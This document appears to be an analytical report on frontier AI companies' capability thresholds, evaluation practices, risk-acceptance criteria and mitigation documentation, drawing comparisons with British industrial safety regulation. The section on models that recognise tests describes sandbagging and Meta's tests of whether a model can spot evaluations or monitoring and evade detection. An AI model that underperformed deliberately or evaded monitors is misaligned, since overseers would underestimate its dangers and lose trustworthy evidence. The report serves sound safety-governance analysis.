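OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI staff will use the agent. Each model first goes through automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a given capability level. For biology, the tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing problems in laboratory work.

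Testers usually remove the model's refusals, because a released model should decline to help with weapons and a poor score could mean either that it lacks the knowledge or that it declined to answer. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Meta also reads transcripts of the tests to look for failures that would be easy to fix. If it might release the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), it also gives the model extra training in the dangerous field, since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. Only seven of the twelve policies METR compared include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in this way.

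If the automated results are inconclusive, OpenAI can carry out a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an outside evaluation, or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI bases this decision on the scores and other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are.

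Meta gives a more mechanical example for cyberattacks. The model first attempts simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to break into a lightly defended target and find a hidden piece of text. Meta estimates the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If this chance is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high, blocks the deployment and then tests it on realistic attacks. Meta would confirm the high rating if, for example, the model completed an attack on a corporate-scale test network without setting off any standard alarms.

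The 75% threshold is more cautious than it sounds because it applies to the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. A model can therefore fail about 87% of its attempts and still trigger the next round of tests. This is appropriate for the threat because an attacker can also try repeatedly.

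Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical level as a safety margin. The alert should go off early enough that the next version of the model does not reach the Critical level before Google tests again. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves mitigations. If Google judges that the model is still far from the Critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold, presumably by raising it. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry could do it for worse reasons, so it would help if Google published each change and its justification.

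Anthropic's first policy included a "6× buffer" to ensure that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It also found that some tests had omitted basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, though it judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It then replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's results. This was honest about the state of the science, but outsiders can check an informal estimate much less easily than a sixfold margin.

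Test results also go out of date when a model changes. OpenAI reassesses a model if, for example, it releases the weights, decides to let customers fine-tune the model, or makes an update that improves the model's abilities by an unexpectedly large amount. After training a model further, Google compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, using evidence such as general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the gain is material and could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. General benchmarks could miss a narrow improvement, such as one in virology, but Google may also run shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and separately analyses a model on release if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

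Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it. OpenAI therefore treats any single set of results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

### What a test can and cannot prove

A low score can be good evidence that a model is below a threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model is above it. OpenAI acknowledges this about some tests in its newer framework.

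Most tests measure only part of a dangerous task. If a model cannot answer written questions about laboratory problems, even with its refusals removed, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work. But a model that answers them all correctly might still be of little help, because the beginner could misunderstand the advice or lack the manual skill to follow it. To measure how much a model helps, researchers can run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. These studies take far more time and money than automated tests.

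Companies can easily show that a weak model hasn't reached a threshold. Once a model passes the easier tests, the company can no longer easily rule the threshold out, but it still has no proof that the model has reached it. OpenAI says it has treated models in this situation as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence. Meta's provisional high rating applies the same principle.

Precaution makes sense because a missing safeguard could contribute to an attack, which is far worse than an unnecessary one blocking a legitimate biologist's question. But precautionary ratings make the tiers less informative. Unless the company says so, outsiders cannot tell whether a model rated "High" has shown the ability or the company could not rule it out. Precaution is also more disruptive at higher levels. In biology, OpenAI's High rating means security controls and safeguards against misuse,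 but a Critical rating could mean stopping development, so the company has a much stronger reason to wait for proof before assigning it.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold at the time for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. This gave the public some of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, without Anthropic having to say that the model had crossed it.

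### Vague wording and moving thresholds

A model's tier often depends on vague words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "material". Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor", which is also vague. OpenAI writes that its CBRN tiers quantify a model's capabilities, but the descriptions contain no quantities. Even with an exact test score, someone has to decide whether a model that scores 70% on a laboratory quiz would give a beginner meaningful help. Companies could reduce this problem by stating in advance what result would count as meaningful, such as a given increase in the share of beginners who complete a task in an uplift study.

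Companies also change their thresholds as models approach them. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed several times since it first appeared:

| Date | Definition or change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
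| February 2026 | A rewritten policy, which refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | A clarification that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

Under the July version, Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, the year's gain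 would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The July change covers situations where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed because good ideas were running out, but using AI to do research brought it back to normal. AI would be responsible for half of the progress, but the second case would not apply. Anthropic's reason is that it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress may stay steady. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but a laboratory could still hand much of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, which would create opportunities for unnoticed errors or sabotage. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI is meant to cover some of that risk.

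The February rewrite matters more because it dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed it. The timing looks bad but does not prove a motive, and the new policy does require regular risk reports. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

Some revisions make a threshold easier to reach. In April 2026 Meta changed its main standard from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute", which a model can meet more easily. At the same time, it softened the consequence of a high rating from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations".

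OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical and described the level in terms close to those of the 2025 text. In this case, the company does not seem to have changed the definition to avoid the rating.

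The companies give reasons for wanting flexibility. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Meta has no fixed set of tests because evaluation is a young science. It ties its thresholds to catastrophic outcomes, which it expects to change less than any particular model's abilities. Google sometimes waits until a model reaches a capability level before deciding on mitigations, because the threats may have changed by then.

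These are good arguments for changing the tests and mitigations but weaker ones for changing the thresholds, since a company can improve how it measures dangerous help without redefining it. Automated research is probably an exception, because nobody had a workable definition to begin with, and Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". When a company changes a threshold, it could rate its current models under both the old and the new wording. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most revisions, which show how the wording has changed but not whether any model's rating would change.

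### Models that recognise tests

Capability tests are accurate only if a model performs as well as it can. A model that can tell when it is being tested might underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Its low scores would then keep it in a lower tier, and its developer would underestimate the danger. OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it.

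Meta tests for the ability directly. In one test, it tries to get a model to perform substantially differently on chosen benchmarks than on control tests. In another, it checks whether the model can carry out a side task that conflicts with its main task while still doing the main task well. A model that can do either goes on to harder tests, in which it has to identify an evaluation or a monitoring system and evade detection.

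A model that is very good at recognising tests might recognise these as well. Meta and Google address this in the wording of their thresholds. In Meta's harder tests, a model counts as capable if the testers cannot rule out evasion with reasonable confidence. Google's Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness applies when, given the model's abilities, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Both companies therefore have to show that the ability is absent, which will get harder as models improve. A company that can no longer show this will have to justify a release by the strength of its mitigations and by evidence of how the model tends to behave.

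## Where the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk is drawn

Once an organisation has assigned a system to a tier and applied mitigations, it has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. It can define its acceptance criteria by placing each risk in a matrix, setting a numerical limit on the probability of a given harm, using a capability level as a proxy for risk, or weighing the risk against the benefits of going ahead. Industries such as chemicals and nuclear power faced this choice decades before AI developers did, and British regulators have explained their approach in unusual detail.

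### Britain's limits on the risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three bands. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the boundaries between them as an individual's annual risk of death.

| Band | Worker | Member of the public | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in rare circumstances |
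| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Maintain good practice |

The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public, on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society". Most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be in the same position, since they would have had no say in the model's release.

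Most nuclear activities fall in the middle band, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) defines tolerating a risk as living with it for some benefit while continuing to look for ways to reduce it. The operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting every further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. A measure is therefore compulsory even if these somewhat outweigh its benefit. No court has fixed a ratio for gross disproportion, but ONR starts from a factor of ten for high risks.

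HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, reduces the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" These would be good questions for an AI developer too, because they put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

HSE writes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Most industries keep risks well below them, and a hazard that dangerous usually also raises the prospect of a disaster, which often determines whether the risk is acceptable before the limit applies. Under a separate criterion for major industrial sites, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The criterion comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers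 judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The criterion is therefore based on a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for burst dams or crushes at sports grounds.

HSE is stricter about new exposure than about existing exposure. It advises against most significant housing developments near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million per year, a tenth of the limit for the public. One reason is that refusing permission is much cheaper than making an existing site safer. The same reasoning favours strict criteria before a model's release, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer cannot recall them. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

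### Errors in risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. The electricity supplier in the first section used a version of this when it multiplied two scores from 1 to 5.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of risk matrices and found that they can rank risks in the wrong order. A simple matrix, with invented figures, might divide likelihood at 50% and damage at £50 million. A hazard below both lines would be rated low, above only one medium, and above both high.

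| Hazard | Chance in a year | Damage | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £35 million | £14 million | Low |
| B | 60% | £15 million | £9 million | Medium |
| C | 15% | £60 million | £9 million | Medium |

A manager who follows the ratings will spend money on B and C before A, although A has the largest expected loss. Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI risks fit this common pattern fairly well, ranging from everyday wrong answers to a possible pandemic.

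Wide cells cause another error. The supplier's lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.1%, so a chance of 1 in 2,000 scores the same as 1 in a billion. This hardly matters for a billing chatbot, but any serious argument about a catastrophe would be about probabilities within that range. Cox also points out that rating uncertain consequences takes judgement, and two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. A matrix can separate trivial risks from obviously serious ones, but it should not be used to decide whether to release a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

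### A numerical limit, worked through

A numerical limit sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten groups attempt a biological attack each year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.5% chance with it. A successful attack kills 1,000 people. Multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the deaths per successful attack gives the expected deaths per year, which is the average over a very long period.

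| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10% | 10 | 0 |
| Model without mitigations | 0.50% | 50 | 40 |
| Mitigations stop 80% of the added harm | 0.18% | 18 | 8 |
| Mitigations stop 95% of the added harm | 0.12% | 12 | 2 |

If the developer had set a limit of five added deaths per year, it could release the model with the stronger mitigations but not with the weaker ones. The stronger mitigations prevent six more expected deaths per year. HSE's withdrawn guide valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so preventing six is worth £9.9 million a year. Under the ALARP test, with a disproportion factor of ten, the developer could refuse the stronger mitigations on grounds of cost only if they added more than £99 million a year to its costs.

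Whether two expected deaths per year is tolerable depends on the type of limit. Spread across eight billion people, it is an individual risk of 1 in 4 billion per year, far inside HSE's broadly acceptable band. But the deaths would come from attacks that each kill 1,000 people, about once every 500 years. In its guide, HSE extends the 50-death criterion to larger accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For 1,000 deaths, that gives 1 in 100,000 per year. The model with the stronger mitigations would exceed this limit by a factor of 200, and its developer would have to stop 99.975% of the added harm to meet it. HSE did not design either limit for AI, but a developer that could choose its criterion after seeing the results could present the same model as negligibly risky or as far too dangerous.

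The number of attempts is probably the least certain input, because few groups have ever tried such an attack and they hide their plans. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists gather information and compare options before deciding what to do. An attacker may well switch to a less protected target when another is reinforced, whereas reinforcing one valve does not make the next more likely to fail. A capable model could also attract groups that would not otherwise have tried. If attempts rose from 10 to 20 because of the model, the model would add 90 expected deaths per year instead of 40.

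The increase in the chance of success is almost as hard to establish. An uplift study can measure how much a model helps volunteers with laboratory tasks, but nobody can run a trial of real attacks. Even if someone could, it would take about 3,000 attempts in each group to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 0.1% and 0.5%. The number of deaths per attack could also vary by orders of magnitude, depending on the agent and the place.

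The developer knows most about its mitigations because it can test them, but it still has to be clear about what it has measured. A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests may stop fewer than 95% of attackers, because they can rephrase a request and try again.

If the estimates of attempts, added chance of success and deaths could each be off by a factor of three, the model would add between 1.5 and 1,080 expected deaths per year without mitigations, and between 0.07 and 54 with mitigations that stop exactly 95%. A limit of five falls well within the second range, so the calculation alone cannot show whether the model with mitigations meets it.

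### Are the estimates good enough to use?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for numerical risk limits despite this uncertainty. A risk limit applies directly to the harm a model is likely to cause, which is what people care about. A capability threshold does so only if someone has worked out how the capability leads to harm. But capabilities are easier to measure reliably, so the paper recommends that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

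In the example, the limit is five added deaths per year. With ten attempts per year and 1,000 deaths per success, the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. If the developer trusts its mitigations to stop 95% of the harm, it can allow a rise of one percentage point before mitigation. Its staff would then identify test results that correspond to a rise of that size. The developer still has to guess the numbers of attempts and deaths, but it does so once, before a finished model is waiting for approval.

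In *Risk Tiers* (2025), which came out of a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues recommend numerical tiers wherever modelling is possible. They consider cyberattacks a good candidate because organisations already report incidents and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones, so forecasters can check their estimates against real incidents. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as loss of control, they suggest tiers based on written scenarios, with capability levels as the fallback. They also recommend larger safety buffers where measurements are less reliable and where the potential harm is greater.

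Some doubt that practice in other industries transfers to AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD.AI article on a discussion linked to the AI Action Summit, warns against the analogy with aviation and nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Engineers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and records from very many flights. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and they replace their models every few months.

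ONR's practice supports the sceptics on misuse. It has nine numerical targets for nuclear safety but does not use this framework for decisions about nuclear security, because an "intelligent adversary" acts in a way that is "not amenable to numerical risk estimation". For security, it relies on qualitative judgements about threats, vulnerable targets and consequences. Since a regulator with long experience of calculating risk does not put a number on sabotage, an AI company should be modest about its own estimate of bioterrorism risk.

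A developer that wants to launch could also abuse the numbers by assuming three attempts a year instead of ten, and nobody could prove it wrong. But a company that calls a risk "acceptable" without giving numbers has also made assumptions about the attackers, and outsiders can't see them. On balance, developers should publish estimates as ranges, with the assumptions behind them, and compare the pessimistic end, rather than a single central estimate, with the limit. In the example, 54 expected deaths is far above the limit of five, so the developer would have to improve its mitigations or find better evidence before release.

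### What the EU's code and the companies specify

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers that sign it to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk but lets them choose where. Under Measure 4.1 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must define tiers for each of the main systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The tiers must be measurable and based on capability, and they may also include estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. The developer must also explain and justify how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

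Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people who get around the mitigations. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. This flexibility is reasonable given how uncertain the numbers are, but it makes the judgement about overall risk very hard to check, because nobody can add a "moderate" cyber risk to a "low" biological one.

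The 1,000-death attack in the example would count as severe harm under OpenAI's newer definition, which starts at more than 50 deaths, but not under its older one, which starts at thousands. Neither definition includes a probability. OpenAI writes that it considers the scale and probability of harm when it assesses residual risk, and that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It does not say what those levels are, so readers cannot tell how large a chance of severe harm it would accept.

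Google has more detailed rules. If a model has not reached any of Google's capability levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. If a model has reached a level for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, Google must judge before external deployment that mitigations have brought the residual risk "to an acceptable level". This is circular as a definition, but Google lists what it considers:

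- how effective the mitigations are
- how widely it will deploy the model
- how often related events have happened, and how severe they were
- the capabilities and mitigations of other publicly available models

Google does not require this judgement for internal deployment or further development, except before high-risk internal deployment of models that have reached a level for automated AI research. It must also find that the model's weights are secure enough. This can mean that they meet a recommended security level or, for example, that their security matches that of comparable models. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It writes that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

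Google uses capability as a stand-in for risk when it automatically passes models below every level. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous because of its propensities or the scale of its use. He proposes combining capability tests with tests for specific harmful behaviour. That would make the pass safer but would require more testing of models that are probably harmless.

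The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' 2025 policies with Measure 4.1. It found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. It described the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as mainly qualitative, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain how they chose theirs. Later policy revisions have made some details of the comparison out of date, but the 2026 frameworks from Google and OpenAI still contain no limit on the probability of harm.

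Only xAI had set clear numerical thresholds. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The institute objected that neither threshold was tied to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. The first is also weaker than it looks, because if each restricted question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of being answered, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Both thresholds are easy to check, but they only limit test scores, and xAI would still have to show how those scores relate to anyone's chance of being harmed.

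The institute paraphrases Measure 4.1 as requiring measurable thresholds "for acceptable systemic risk", which is stricter than the final text. A company can satisfy the final text with measurable capability tiers and a good argument that they keep risk acceptable. Few people claim to know the right thresholds, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) says they remain unclear. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, attributes the difficulty partly to the speed of AI development and a still immature understanding of the risks.

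### Weighing risk against benefit

A developer may argue that a risk is worth taking because the model will do more good than harm. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count in principle, since people lose something when a company withholds a useful model, but they would have risk tiers concentrate on harm until there are better ways to measure benefits and weigh them against harms. They find benefits even harder to measure than risks. Nobody can predict how much one model will contribute to a cancer treatment, and there is no agreed way to compare economic growth with deaths in a terrorist attack.

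British regulators first check whether a risk exceeds an upper limit. If it does, they tolerate it only in exceptional circumstances, however profitable the activity. If it doesn't, the operator can argue that a particular safety measure costs too much, but only relative to the risk it would remove. Google's rule on model weights is looser. Google can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, and the rule sets no upper limit on those risks.

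A developer that cites benefits to justify a release should count only those it would lose by choosing a safer form of release. Suppose the model in the example would save 100 lives a year by speeding up vaccine research, against two expected deaths. If the developer could save 95 of those lives by giving access only to vetted laboratories, without adding to the risk of an attack, then opening the model to everyone would save five more lives against the same two expected deaths. That decision is much closer than 100 against two, and the uncertainty in the estimate of two could easily reverse it.

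### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a model is all the harm people could be expected to do with it. Its marginal risk is the harm its release adds, given the other systems people could use. Suppose a competitor already offers an unprotected model that raises the chance of a successful attack to 0.5%. A second model with the same ability and no mitigations has an absolute risk of 40 expected deaths per year, but its marginal risk is roughly zero because attackers can already use the competitor's model.

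Google's comparison with other available models is a marginal test. Google writes that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations. Some companies apply similar logic when they reserve the right to relax their rules in response to competitors. The reasoning has some force, because if withholding a model would protect nobody, it only deprives potential users.

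The EU's code contains a marginal-risk rule that is narrower than Google's. A developer does not have to apply the code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sound, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model and no one can withdraw the stronger one. Google's test also covers models that run only on a company's own servers. The owner of such a model could later add filters, which would remove Google's justification while Google's model remained in use.

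Marginal tests fail more seriously when several companies rely on them. If two identical unprotected models are on the market, withdrawing only one would save nobody, so each company could point to the other's model to justify keeping its own available. Withdrawing both would save 40 expected lives a year. Marginal tests also let through the series of small improvements described in the previous section. If four successive releases each raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, each adds ten expected deaths a year. All four would pass a marginal limit of ten, but together they would add 40.

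An absolute limit prevents this, but it can block a release that would make no difference to the overall risk. It also needs a baseline, and Koessler and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as unsettled. One company's limit also cannot control the total risk, and Caputo and colleagues stress that society bears the risk from all developers together.

The best compromise is probably to compare the risk after every release with the risk on one fixed date, and to cap the total increase since then. The fourth company in the example would have to count 40 added deaths instead of ten, and would fail a limit of ten unless its mitigations were strong. It could still ask for an exception if attackers could already download an equally capable model, as long as it named the model and showed that its own release would not make an attack easier.

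## What a mitigation plan must document

A developer that claims to have met its acceptance criteria should be able to show how in a mitigation plan, which records a risk, the measures against it, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The person who decides at the release gate has usually not built the system or run the tests, so they depend heavily on the plan. Investigators will also want it if something goes wrong.

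Companies and regulators have different names for the mitigation plan. OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, Anthropic writes a Risk Report, and Meta writes a preparedness report. Google writes a residual risk assessment, plus a safety case for models at its Critical levels. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice write a Model Report. For high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, the EU's AI Act requires a technical file, and Annex IV lists its contents.

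### What goes into the plan

A plan should first state the exact system version and use it covers, because test results for one version or group of users may not hold for another. Annex IV requires both, along with the version's relation to earlier ones. A company with many models must also say which ones the plan covers. Anthropic sets a coverage date for each Risk Report, no more than 30 days before publication, and includes every model public on that date. It also includes models used only by its staff if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research always counts as one of these.

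The plan should then describe each path to harm separately, because "misuse" covers paths that need different safeguards. A beginner might ask a chatbot for laboratory advice. A thief might copy the model's weights and train away its refusals, which a filter on the chatbot would not prevent. OpenAI's Safeguards Report therefore matches each path to the safeguards and security controls against it, so a reviewer can quickly spot a path that has none.

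Each measure needs a description specific enough for an outsider to check that it is running. "Human oversight" could mean a doctor who examines every patient or a clerk who approves 400 cases a day. Evidence that the measure works should include the size of the test, who ran it and which version they tested. Annex IV requires the people responsible to date and sign their test reports. The EU's code requires random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests, so that a reader can judge whether responses labeled as refusals were in fact refusals.

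Where possible, the plan should express residual risk as an amount of harm, such as the number of patients harmed per year, because "low" means different things to different readers. Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains for each kind of catastrophe, then the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

Known limits are the situations that the tests did not cover and the groups for whom the system works less well. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. OpenAI's Safeguards Report must include notable limitations in the information it contains. An approver should be suspicious of a plan that lists no limits, because every test leaves something out.

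Every measure also needs an owner, and every unfinished measure needs a deadline. Otherwise, a developer could count a filter that nobody is building as a mitigation. Anthropic's policy makes one officer responsible for implementing the whole policy and does not require an owner for each measure. It puts planned improvements in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic promises to report any goals it misses.

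Monitoring shows whether a measure keeps working after release, and Annex IV requires the provider to document its monitoring plan. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. The public could therefore learn of a weakened safeguard several months after the change.

The EU's code also requires the developer to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe because it cannot plan a cyberattack lasting several days. Once the developer writes down that this argument would fail if the model gained that ability, its staff know what to test for in the next version, and critics can point out if the condition is met.

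The last item is a name and a date, which make someone answerable for accepting the risk that remains.

### The documents compared

| Document | Main contents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | What the model can do; each path to harm, the safeguards against it, how well they work, residual risk and limitations | No stated level of acceptable risk |
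| Google: residual risk assessment and safety case | How effective the mitigations are, how widely Google will deploy the model, past incidents, and other available models; at Critical levels, a full argument for safety | No stated level of acceptable risk; other companies' weak safeguards can help to justify a release |
| Meta: preparedness report | How Meta assessed the model and why it decided to deploy it | Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios |
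| Anthropic: Risk Report | Risks of all covered models, mitigations, residual risk, benefits, and changes since the last report | Not tied to a release |
| EU code: Model Report | Model versions, tests, mitigations, why the risk is acceptable and when that reasoning would fail | The developer chooses its own tiers, and the public sees at most a summary |
| EU Act: Annex IV file | Purpose, design, data, test reports, accuracy, human oversight, risk management and monitoring | The provider judges what is acceptable, and the file is not public |

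OpenAI reports on capabilities and safeguards separately, which helps a reviewer because confidence in a filter cannot then influence the rating of the model's inherent risk. OpenAI notes that this pair of reports parallels an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI also requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model that reaches High or Critical in any area and can carry out long plans without human direction.

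Anthropic has since moved to a single periodic report on all of its models. A combined report can address risks that build up across several models, but it may not be ready when the company has to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic partly solves this by analyzing significantly more capable models separately. When it deploys a model internally between reports, it uses the next report to review whether that decision still looks reasonable. The review may improve later decisions, but it comes too late to change the original one.

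Anthropic also has rules for arguments about marginal risk. If it concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must describe how its capabilities and mitigations compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. This is a good requirement because it makes the company show its evidence for an argument that is otherwise very convenient. Anthropic must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

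### One complete entry

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI assistant in its emergency department. The assistant reads a patient's symptoms and suggests one of five urgency levels, and a nurse makes the decision. The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a company selling this system in Europe would need an Annex IV file once the rules apply. The hospital's own plan might contain the following entry. All details are invented.

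| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and version | Triage assistant 2.3, in this hospital's emergency department, for adults who do not need an interpreter |
| Path to harm | The assistant rates an urgent patient (level 1 or 2) as non-urgent, the nurse agrees, and treatment starts too late |
| Measured error rate | Without mitigations, the assistant rated 124 of 2,000 urgent patients too low (6.2%). The cases came from past records that the developer had not used, and two senior doctors judged their urgency |
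| Target | At most 2%, including at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval |
| Mitigations | Ordinary software marks any patient with a dangerous pulse, blood pressure or oxygen level as urgent, whatever the assistant suggests. The nurse records her own rating before she sees the assistant's, and the more urgent rating applies |
| Test result | With the software rule, 64 of the 2,000 were rated too low (3.2%). With both measures, the figure was 22 (1.1%, with a confidence interval of 0.7% to 1.7%). Nurses working without the assistant rated 60 too low (3%) |
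| Residual risk | The department sees 40,000 patients a year, of whom 6,000 are urgent. About 66 of these will get too low a rating, and possibly about 100. Nurses alone would miss about 180 |
| Known limits | Nurses in the test rated written records, not people in a busy waiting room. Among patients over 75, 12 of 500 got too low a rating (2.4%), which is above the target. More non-urgent patients will get an urgent rating, and a separate entry covers the resulting delays |
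| Owner and deadline | The head of emergency nursing. Software rule and staff training complete before launch on 1 March; an extra check for patients over 75 tested by 30 June |
| Monitoring | The treating doctor records how urgent each case turned out to be, and the owner counts the errors every month. More than 10 in a month leads to an investigation |
| When the justification fails | A new version of the assistant, its use for other patients, or nurses seeing its suggestion before they record their own |
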